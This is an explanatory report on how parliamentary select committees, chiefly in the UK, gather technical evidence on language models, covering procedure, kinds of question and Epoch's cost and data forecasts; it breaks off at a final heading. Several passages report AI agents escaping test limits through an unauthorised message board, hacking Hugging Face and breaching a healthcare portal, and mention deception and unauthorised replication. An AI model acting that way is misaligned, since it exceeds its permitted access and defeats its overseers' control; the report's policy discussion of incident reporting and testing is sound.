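# Technical evidence to parliamentary inquiries on language models

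## How a parliamentary inquiry takes evidence

A select committee is a group of members of a parliament who investigate a subject, take evidence about it and publish a report with recommendations. Both chambers of the British Parliament, the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, have such committees. In recent years some of them have investigated large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most members are not specialists, so they ask outsiders what the models can do, how fast they are improving and what harm they could cause. Some build or sell the models. Others are independent technical analysts, people or groups who measure AI systems or forecast their progress but do not develop or sell the models in question.

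The main cases here are two British inquiries. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models in July 2023, and it ended with a debate in November 2024. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a wider inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance in October 2026, and that inquiry is still running.

### From a subject to a call for evidence

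The University of Lincoln's *Engaging with Parliament* (2021) divides the usual course of an inquiry into seven stages, from the launch to the government's response. A committee chooses its own subject within the remit its House has set. The remit of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee is "the media, digital and the creative industries", according to *Select committees*, a chapter of the House's guide to procedure. In 2023 the committee had thirteen members, and the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston chaired it. It chose language models because they were a fairly contained case study of generative AI, according to its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), and it considered only the next three years.

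The next step is a call for evidence, a published list of questions with a deadline. The committee issued its call on 7 July 2023, in a notice headed *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), and set a deadline of 5 September, which gave contributors sixty days, mostly during the summer holidays. The call had six numbered questions on the models' likely development, their opportunities and risks, and regulation at home and abroad. Anyone may reply to such a call without answering every question.

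A committee can also ask people for evidence directly. UK Parliament's *Large language models* page lists ten letters that Baroness Stowell sent to regulators on 14 September, including the Financial Conduct Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The committee appears to have published the regulators' replies as evidence under ten consecutive reference numbers.

In 2026 the Commons committee worked in a different order, holding a hearing on 13 October and announcing the inquiry the next day in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It promised narrower calls for evidence on particular strands of work instead of one general call. It published the first of these on 18 November, together with the first report. An analyst who had waited for a general call would have had no obvious way to contribute to that report, although it lists some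 published written evidence.

### The rules for a written submission

The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) asks for short submissions in plain English, with numbered paragraphs and an explanation of any technical term. An earlier edition, which the doctoral training partnership Northern Bridge quotes in *Select Committees*, recommended at most 3,000 words and a summary in bullet points. The Lords inquiry received over 900 pages, with reference numbers running to LLM0120, so the average submission was seven or eight pages long, which leaves little room for a statistical method. Charts are welcome, but the upload system strips out much of the formatting around them.

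The text must also be new, so a research group cannot submit a paper it has already published, though it can cite or attach one. The group cannot put its submission on its own website until the committee has published it, and even then it needs the staff's permission. The committee may decline a submission or publish only part of it. Contributors can ask the committee to publish their text without their name, or to keep it confidential so that only members read it. The committee decides whether to agree.

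Published evidence stays online permanently, so an estimate of what a model cost or how well it scored remains on the record long after better data have replaced it. UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee* asks contributors who find a mistake to contact the committee as soon as they can. It also requires them to confirm, if asked, that the text truly represents their views, even if others helped write it.

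Parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from using evidence formally given to a committee as the basis of civil or criminal proceedings against the witness or anybody else. This could matter a good deal to a former employee who describes safety practices inside an AI company. The protection does not cover a submission that its author released before the committee did. Deliberately misleading a committee can amount to contempt of the House, which the Committee of Privileges can investigate.

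### Hearings

Oral evidence is the answers that invited witnesses give at a committee hearing. Committees often choose witnesses from the people who wrote in, because a submission interested the members or because something was missing from the written evidence. However, witnesses need not have written in, and writing in does not guarantee an invitation. Of the 41 expert witnesses in the Lords inquiry, roughly half had sent nothing in writing. The first hearing took place on 12 September 2023, a week after the deadline for submissions, so the committee is very unlikely to have read them all before choosing that panel. By 28 November it had heard thirteen panels and asked 145 numbered questions.

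According to a House of Lords guide for witnesses (2018), witnesses receive a list of likely questions in the week before the hearing, though members may depart from it. Sessions generally last 40 to 90 minutes. The guide discourages slides and heavy reliance on prepared answers, so a witness who wants to present a graph has to send it in writing. Members usually meet in private before the hearing. UK Parliament's *Large language models* timetable set aside half an hour for this before the ministers' hearing on 28 November.

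According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked four witnesses at the opening session to separate hype from reality. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, thought the technology was underhyped because the computing resource available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. Ben Brooks of Stability AI replied that attention to ever larger models overlooked a wave of smaller developers building on openly released ones. Both claims describe measurable trends, but members had no way to check them during the session. A witness who lacks a figure can offer to write to the committee afterwards, and the committee usually publishes the answer as further written evidence.

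### The adviser and the staff

A clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer staffed the Lords inquiry. The clerk runs the inquiry and helps the chair draft the report. For technical advice, the committee appointed Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as its specialist adviser. A former adviser to another Lords committee, writing for the charity-sector news site Civil Society, described the job as briefing the chair and members, advising on the choice of witnesses, suggesting questions, assessing the evidence and commenting on the draft. The adviser may therefore be the most important reader of a submission that relies on a method members cannot judge.

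The adviser's connections matter for the same reason. Wooldridge was a director of research at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which gave written and oral evidence to the inquiry. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published this interest and the steps taken to contain it. Wooldridge agreed not to disclose information about the inquiry and to stay out of policy work on its core topics while it lasted. Members also declare interests. Lord Kamall, for instance, was a consultant to two think tanks that had published on AI.

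Members can also draw on the research staff of Parliament's libraries. The House of Commons Library published a briefing, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), on 12 October 2026, the day before the Commons committee's first hearing.

Committees also learn informally. In December 2023 the peers visited the London offices of the software company Intuit, where they met small businesses that used AI. A week later they visited Google and University College London.

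### Report, reply and debate

In the Lords, the chair puts a draft report before the committee and the majority settles the text. Members who disagree cannot publish a minority report, but they can propose amendments or a whole alternative draft. If the committee votes on these, the minutes show which members were outvoted. Footnotes in the finished report cite the evidence for its statements. "Q 3" refers to the third question at the hearings, and a number such as LLM0081 refers to a written submission. A list at the back names everyone who contributed, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.

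The Lords committee published its report on 2 February 2024, just under seven months after the call for evidence. The government has committed to replying to such reports within two months where possible, but this reply took three. The UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) appeared on 2 May, and Baroness Stowell sent the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, a critical letter the same day.

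The House debated the report on 21 November 2024, on a neutral motion to "take note" of it, which commits nobody to the recommendations. By then the government that wrote the reply had lost a general election. In Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the official record of the debate, the Labour peer Lord Knight of Weymouth complained of the House's "conscious incompetence" in technology, with most members leaving the subject to a few regulars.

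More than sixteen months had passed since the call for evidence, a long time in this field. The Commons committee moved much faster in 2026. It agreed its first report four weeks after its first hearing and published it on 18 November, after 36 days. That speed favours analysts who already have measurements.

### What a committee can compel

Nearly all select committees have the power to send for "persons, papers and records". In principle they can require witnesses to attend and answer questions, and companies to hand over documents. In practice they invite witnesses, and the House of Lords treats a summons as a last resort, for a witness who has refused repeated invitations and whose evidence is vital to the inquiry. If the witness still refuses, the committee reports the matter to the House as an apparent contempt.

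Lords committees cannot compel witnesses outside UK jurisdiction, and most developers of the strongest models are headquartered in the United States or China. Publicity can partly make up for this. In September 2026 the Commons committee published its letters of invitation under the heading *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), and all four companies sent someone.

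Demanding papers also differs from testing a model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is the government body that tests frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time). Even AISI relies on the companies' voluntary cooperation, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A committee also cannot oblige the government to follow its recommendations.

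For congressional hearings in the United States, committee staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them before anyone sends an invitation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. Members of the minority party have the right to call witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, under a rule described in *House Committee Hearings* (2025). Each member has five minutes to question each witness, and staff may draft additional questions afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006). There is no equivalent of the British open call, through which an analyst can submit evidence without an invitation.

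The American rules require more disclosure from witnesses. A form from the House Science Committee Democrats quotes the rule that non-governmental witnesses must disclose related federal grants and contracts, and related payments from foreign governments, from the previous 36 months. In the Lords' guide for witnesses, the section on interests covers members' interests.

### Language models in plain words

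Baroness Stowell's first substantive question in 2023 was what a large language model is. It is a program that continues a text. It has a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate the probability of each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next in a passage. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, and so are the predictions. During training, the developer feeds the program text, much of it gathered automatically from websites. At each step, an algorithm compares the program's prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Brooks told the first hearing that the training text runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of words.

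This first phase is called pre-training. In the next phase, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions or do specialised tasks. Developers also connect models to other software so that the models can work as agents, carrying out a series of steps such as searching websites and running programs.

Training a language model does not produce a list of what it can do, so somebody has to test it to find out. The weights are only numbers, and researchers cannot always trace how a given input led to a given output. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned the peers against expecting a language model to be always correct because it runs on a computer. The model learns from what people have written and makes mistakes of its own.

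The Lords committee used "compute" for the hardware, software and infrastructure that advanced AI requires. Analysts often use the word more narrowly to mean training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The narrower sense gives a single number that can be compared across models from different years and companies.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the share a model gets right. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, so every benchmark is an evaluation, but many evaluations have no answer key. For example, testers might check whether an agent follows its instructions when breaking them would be easier, or compare how well two groups do a task, one with the model's help and one without.

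### Who sends evidence

The Lords inquiry heard from AI companies, universities, regulators, publishers, trade bodies, charities and individuals. The evidence each could give depended a good deal on their role.

| Contributor | Examples from the Lords inquiry | What they know at first hand | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind | Their own training runs, costs, internal tests and unreleased models | Rivals' internal data; distance from the commercial result |
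| Academics | David Barber of University College London, the Oxford Internet Institute | Methods, published research, openly released models | The inside of closed models; large computing budgets |
| Learned and professional societies | Royal Statistical Society, Royal Academy of Engineering, BCS | Their members' experience and professional standards | Measurements of their own |
| Campaign and public-interest groups | Full Fact, Connected by Data | Effects on the people they work with | Technical access |
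| Rights holders | Publishers Association, Getty Images | Ownership and licensing of the works that developers may use for training | A full record of the training data |
| Regulators and government | Ofcom, the science department | Their own powers, staffing and plans | Guaranteed access to models |
| Measurement groups | Epoch | Trends across many companies' models | Figures that developers keep secret |

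These are tendencies, and one body can fit two rows of the table. The submissions varied less in form than in who wrote them. BCS, the professional body for computing, went through the call for evidence question by question, as did *Capabilities and Trends of Large Language Models*, the paper Nyamande (2023) prepared on its behalf.

Developers hold the most detailed information, and they also have the most to gain or lose from what a committee concludes. Measurement groups work from research papers, hardware specifications and tests they can run on released models, and they have to infer the rest. But they can apply one method to every company's models, which no single developer is well placed to do.

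Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that studies trends in AI, submitted paper LLM0002 but did not appear at a hearing. Three years later, the Commons committee listed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a witness on the opening panel of *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), an hour before the companies.

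## What inquiries ask about capabilities and risks

A measurement is useful to a committee only if it helps answer a question its members have. In 2023 the Lords committee began by asking how language models would develop over the next three years. Members accepted that such forecasts are very uncertain and asked what would give people more confidence in them.

### The Lords call of 2023

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reprinted the whole call as an appendix to its report. In shortened form, it had these six questions:

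1. How will models develop over the next three years, and how can anyone become better at predicting this?
2. What are the greatest opportunities and risks in that period, and how should people think about risk here?
3. Does the AI White Paper, the government's policy paper of March 2023, deal adequately with language models, or do they need rules of their own? What follows if open-source models, which anyone can download and run, proliferate?
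4. Do regulators have the expertise and resources they need?
5. What options exist for reducing the risks and gaining the benefits, with or without regulation? At what stage of a model's life would they work best, and how can the government guard against unintended consequences?
6. How does the British approach compare with those of the EU, the United States and China? How far should international competition affect it?

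Only the first two questions come under the heading "Capabilities and trends". The other four concern regulation, and people who measure models can help answer only parts of them. For instance, the importance of open-source models depends partly on how far they trail the best closed ones, which testers can measure by giving both the same tasks. But testers have no special knowledge of whether Ofcom has enough staff.

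The committee's introduction to the questions contained no measurement of any model. Its only estimates, taken from a Goldman Sachs report, were that the world economy could gain $7 trillion over ten years and that 300 million jobs were exposed to automation. The committee described dangerous behaviour as a possibility, writing that some models "might develop counterintuitive or perverse ways of achieving aims".

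### The questions of autumn 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the incident on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what it implied for Britain's safety arrangements and which reporting requirements applied to such events. She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models robustly before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan had two weeks to reply.

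The rest of the letter was about a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, and planned to stay on while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah asked what assessment of the conflict had preceded the decision, what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal. Clifford had once answered the same committee's questions for the government. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) lists him as the prime minister's representative for that year's AI Safety Summit.

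The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI, the government's AI testers. In a letter to AISI's director on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that a July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne wrote that the committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

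On 22 September the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published examples of what it might ask Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic:

- **Testing:** whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent safety tests, or whether the law should require tests before release.
- **Incidents:** whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing.
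- **Competition:** what stops rivalry between companies or countries from lowering safety standards, and which international requirements should be compulsory.

On 18 November, the committee called for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies, that year. Technical analysts could help by working out which obligations an outsider could verify. A limit on training compute, for example, is of little use if nobody can tell when a developer has exceeded it.

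Contributors will have to write without knowing much about the government's plans. The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked whether the presidency would cover the security of AI systems, AI-assisted cyber attacks and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Foreign Office replied on 27 November, promising details after the G20's Miami summit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

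### Human rights and the Australian inquiry

Other inquiries in 2025 and 2026 asked similar questions about testing and responsibility, but often about different harms. According to its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protected human rights from AI. The committee received over 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten hearings. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and whether people could get redress. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that members also raised child safety and existential risk with Meta, Microsoft and the minister at the last hearing, in February 2026.

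Two exchanges at a hearing the previous month were more closely related to testing. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, records Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws asking what technical measures companies should have in place before they release an application. Sir Desmond Swayne asked how anyone would assess a model's harms after release, and how reliable the assessment could be when the model's workings are so opaque.

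Australia's federal parliament set up an AI committee in August 2026, and the committee soon had an incident to investigate. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the healthcare system, and that the public did not learn of it until September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents. In early advice to the prime minister, the committee proposed placing independent experts inside the leading companies, which went further than the British questions about testing. It also took up copyright, as the peers had in 2023. None of the three examples that the Commons committee published for the companies mentioned copyright.

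The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) predicted a "parliamentary pile-on" for the visiting companies, but some commentators doubted that they got one. *AI Select Committee*, published by The Point, a site run by the Australia Institute think tank, questioned whether the hearings were scrutiny or a sales pitch. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Guardian that the committee should have asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reported that when Walsh later appeared as a witness, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied any. Duniam's complaint was partly defensive, but it was reasonable. An analyst who knows which figures a company withholds can give members a precise question before the hearing, which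 may help them more than another submission.

### Five kinds of question

These questions fall into five kinds, depending on what would count as an answer: a present fact, a forecast, a cause, the effect of a proposed rule, or a value judgement. Many combine more than one kind.

Some questions are about present facts, such as Onwurah's question about which reporting requirements apply to AI incidents. A lawyer could answer it from existing laws and agreements. For technical facts, the evidence is usually test results for a named version of a model, on a stated task and date. A figure without those details is nearly useless. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an AI ethics consultant, told the human rights committee that most foundation models (general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) have "up to 60% hallucinations", meaning invented or false answers, but named no model or task, so members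 could not check the figure. Onwurah also asked whether the reporting requirements were adequate. To answer that, somebody first has to say what the requirements should achieve.

**Forecast.** Answering "How will large language models develop over the next three years?" requires a series of past measurements long enough to show a rate of change, and some reason to expect that rate to continue. To address the peers' follow-up about confidence, forecasters can give probabilities for events that others can later confirm, then publish their scores. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

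The peers' own forecasts are hard to score in this way. They wrote that leaps beyond the best existing models were "possible" within three years, which could hardly turn out wrong. They defined a catastrophe as over 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, but described its probability only as "not likely".

The Commons committee asked what prevents competition from producing a race to the bottom in safety. Members who ask this assume that competition lowers safety standards. To check that, an analyst would want to know how long each company tested each model, which safeguards it dropped, and how close a rival was to a similar release. The companies hold most of these records. Shorter testing just before a rival's launch could be a result of competition, but it could also be a result of automating the tests, so the analyst would need to compare releases made under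 competitive pressure with releases made without it.

**Effect of a proposed rule.** In October 2025 a parliamentarian asked the science department to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. Narayan's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the existing arrangement, under which AISI works with developers voluntarily and has tested over 30 models. Estimating what compulsion would add requires knowing how often a test had led a developer to fix something or delay a release, and what had gone wrong with models that AISI never saw. Even then the comparison could mislead, because a developer may withhold the models most likely to do badly. Experience from a country that had made testing compulsory would help.

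A related question in 2026 was about independent assessments before anyone develops systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included the general policy that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, which leaves open what the regulation would do.

Some questions call for a value judgement, such as whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing. Data can show how often companies and outside testers have disagreed, what the tests cost and what the public thinks, but not how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later wrote that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

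Tech Monitor reported that a parliamentary committee had asked the government which performance indicators, or what amount of computing power, would trigger a decision to legislate. Ministers would have to choose the threshold, and analysts could then measure which models had crossed it.

### Dividing "is it safe?"

People often ask whether a model is safe, but no test can answer the question in that form. Suppose a company plans to release an agent that can browse the web and run programs. Even if members worry only about break-ins to other people's computers, asking whether the agent is safe involves at least seven smaller questions.

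| Narrower question | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is it, with which tools and safeguards? | Present fact | The company's record of the system on release |
| Can it break into a typical company network if a user tells it to? | Present fact | Success rates on practice networks |
| Does it leave its test area when nobody has told it to? | Present fact | Logs from many repeated trials |
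| How much more can a novice do with it than without it? | Cause | Results from two groups, formed at random, only one of which has the agent |
| Will the next version be much better at this? | Forecast | Scores for earlier versions, with dates |
| Would compulsory outside testing reduce break-ins? | Effect of a rule | Problems that outside testers found and developers fixed, compared with what happened without such tests |
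| How many break-ins would be tolerable, given the benefits? | Value judgement | A decision by somebody accountable for it |

Even a very good result on one row leaves considerable uncertainty. If testers make 300 harmful requests and the agent refuses them all, it might still comply with 1% of such requests in general. An agent with that failure rate would pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. If users then made 100,000 similar requests a month, about 1,000 would succeed. The calculation also assumes that real users ask in the same way as the testers, but they may try much harder to get round the safeguards.

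Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI systems meant to be safe by design, gave the human rights committee four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as deception, leaks of private data, and harm that builds up over long use, such as unhealthy emotional attachment. Each needs a different test. For example, members would learn nothing from two weeks of break-in trials on practice networks about how months of conversation affect a teenager. James Drayson of Locai Labs, a British AI company, said that a model for customer service carries quite different risks from one for health.

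The meaning of "safe" also depends on who does the testing. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the government said the renamed institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A good result from the institute would therefore do little to address the human rights committee's worry that AI profiling of prisoners disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. Analysts would have to compare the profiling system's error rates between groups to assess that.

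### From what models might do to what they had done

None of the six questions in 2023 mentioned incident reporting or independent tests, but both were prominent in the British questions of September 2026. Anybody could reply to the Lords call, whereas in 2026 the committees questioned a minister and named companies about events that had already taken place.

Some of this contrast arises because general calls for evidence tend to concern the future, while letters about incidents concern the past. Parliamentary interest in compulsory testing also predated the Hugging Face incident, as the written question of October 2025 and Baroness Kennedy's question in January 2026 show. The incidents gave members something specific to ask about. In 2023 a contributor could only discuss whether an agent might escape its test limits, but three years later members could ask when the company noticed, whom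 it told, and whether anyone outside had seen the evidence.

AISI's experience had also made the question of who may check models more pressing. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that AISI, then still new, had been unable to access some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed at the 2023 summit to allow such access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the Commons committee asked whether companies should decide for themselves. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its long-term inquiry in October and promised to test the accounts of government and industry against independent evidence.

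MPs still ask for forecasts. On 30 November 2026 Byrne asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies starting to use AI to improve AI without humans in the loop, and the danger of losing control. Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records Burnham's reply, in which he read from a letter AISI had sent the day before. AISI reported evidence that AI was already speeding up the development of new models, but considered it "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

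## Estimates of training cost, computing power and data

Epoch answered part of the Lords committee's first question, about the next three years, by estimating how much money and text developers would need. That period ended in September 2026, so readers can now compare the estimates with what happened.

### Two estimates with a deadline

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took two figures from Epoch's submission (cited as LLM002). According to paragraph 17 of the committee's report, a leading model could cost $600 million to $3 billion to develop within three years. According to paragraph 26, Epoch expected developers to exhaust publicly available high-quality sources, such as books, news, scientific articles and open source repositories, within three years. They would then turn to lower-quality sources or more innovative techniques.

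Both paragraphs give the result without the calculations behind it. Readers can't tell from them whether $600 million to $3 billion is a statistical interval or a pair of scenarios, or what "developing" covers. They have to reconstruct the method from Epoch's published papers, and it may differ from the one behind Epoch's submission.

### From operations to dollars

The usual way to estimate training cost starts from training compute, which outsiders can often estimate even when the developer has published no costs. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 8.2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest models of early 2023.

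The next step is to work out how long the chips would take:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

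Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, the developer achieves 40% of that, and each chip costs $2 an hour. Each chip then does 1.44×10^18 operations an hour. A training run of 2×10^25 operations would take about 14 million chip-hours and cost about $28 million. With 20,000 chips, it would take about a month.

Modest changes to the assumptions substantially affect the estimated cost. At 30% utilisation and $3 an hour, the same run costs $56 million. Outsiders often have to guess both numbers, so an estimate for a single model could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Growth rates are more reliable because if an analyst makes the same mistake about every model, it cancels out when they compare one year with the next.

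A training cost of $40 million in 2023 would reach $625 million in 2026 if it multiplied by 2.5 each year, and just under $3 billion if it multiplied by 4.2. These rates reproduce the range that the peers quoted, but the starting figure is only an illustration. Epoch published a $40 million estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, after the inquiry had ended its hearings.

Epoch AI's earlier research gave mixed support for growth that fast. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (January 2023) covered 124 systems released since 2009. The cost of the final training run had grown about threefold a year across all of them, but only about 1.6-fold a year among the largest systems since late 2015. A cost of $40 million would grow to about $1.2 billion after three years at the first rate and about $160 million at the second.

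The January study also forecast, partly from its author's judgement, that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. It assumed that this cost would then grow about 1.6-fold a year. One year of growth at that rate gives roughly $600 million for 2026, the bottom of the range in the Lords report. The match could be a coincidence, but Epoch could have reached the lower figure without assuming very fast growth.

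### What the formula leaves out

The formula estimates the cost of one successful training run. It excludes the earlier costs of employing researchers and engineers, testing ideas on smaller models and any abandoned attempts. It also excludes the cost of constructing the buildings and connecting them to the power supply. The Lords report noted in a footnote that further infrastructure costs could be substantial.

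Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated several of these items in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They based their main figures on the value the hardware loses during the run rather than on rental prices, because large developers tend to own their chips or rent them under private agreements. They assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year. On their formula, a chip that costs $30,000, including its share of the server and network, loses about $1.10 an hour. This would reduce the $28 million in the example to about $15 million, plus electricity. Rental prices also gave costs about twice as high on average in their data.

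They also estimated that development as a whole, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, used between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final training run. For the four models they studied closely, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost, counting company shares as pay, and electricity for 2% to 6%. They left out the cost of data centre buildings and of acquiring training data.

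For GPT-4 alone, the choice of what to count changes the answer by a factor of twenty:

| What the figure counts | Estimate for GPT-4 | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware value used up in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Hardware value used up over the whole of development | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Cost "to train and develop" | About $100 million | Ben Brooks of Stability AI, at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's first hearing |
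| Buying all the hardware used | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

Each of these figures could be the right one for some purpose. A competition authority that wants to know how much money a new company must raise would look at the cost of buying the hardware or renting it from a cloud company. A member who wants to know how much developers will spend on each generation of models needs the development cost. The estimates are of little use to a committee unless it knows how each one is defined.

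### The cost estimate in 2026

On the narrow definition, costs probably ended up a little below Epoch's range. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 that record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. A tenfold rise from $40 million gives $400 million in 2023 prices. Cottier and colleagues had expected somewhat higher costs. They found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

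However, another Epoch figure implies a higher cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, says training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year. If GPT-4's cost had grown at that rate until July 2026, it would have reached about $2.6 billion, well inside the range. The 3.5-fold rate is a general trend, while the chart follows individual record-holders, and only those whose developers have released enough information for an estimate, so it could well be missing some expensive runs. I would put more weight on the chart than on the extrapolation, but neither is conclusive.

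Training costs are much higher if they include all computing for research and development, not only the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, the generation of artificial training data and basic research. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which Epoch AI interprets as its spending on computing for research and development. These totals cover a company's spending for a whole year, not the cost of one model. But even if Anthropic had divided its spending equally among five models, each would have cost over $800 million.

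Epoch's range was therefore about right to the nearest factor of ten. A member who had assumed in 2023 that leading models would keep costing around $100 million would have been badly wrong. The wording caused more uncertainty than the forecast did, because the top of the range is five times the bottom, whereas OpenAI's total research computing in 2024 cost ten times as much as its final training runs.

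Total spending on computing has risen faster still. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, Epoch AI reports. Much of this money pays for answering customers' requests, so neither figure is the cost of training alone.

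### When demand for text overtakes supply

Epoch's second estimate depends on how much text exists, how much the largest models use, and how fast that use is growing. The method comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024).

The revised version of the paper starts with the number of web pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

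They then made two adjustments. Because much of the web is repetitive or badly written, they judged that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it without making their models much worse. They also multiplied the supply by three to five, because a model can usefully be trained on the same text several times. The adjustments nearly cancel out, since keeping a fifth of the text and using it four times is equivalent to 80% of the original amount, or about 400 trillion tokens.

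The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 40-fold in a little over four years and reach the estimated stock of 400 trillion tokens in 2028. Allowing for the uncertainties, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, or a year or two earlier if they trained models on more text than is efficient.

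Because use grows so fast, a large error in the estimated stock of text changes the date only slightly. Ten times as much text would last about two and a half years longer. The growth rate matters more. The Lords report quotes a government paper that put growth in the use of training data at over 50% a year. At exactly 50%, the same calculation gives nine years instead of four.

The 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues also counted all public text that survives filtering, rather than only books, news and other high-quality sources. Epoch had expected those sources to last until about 2026, the date still given in paragraph 26 of the peers' report. The 2024 paper cited findings that well-filtered web pages can be better training material than hand-picked collections. If so, developers could exhaust the books and news without much harm to their models.

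### Did the text run out?

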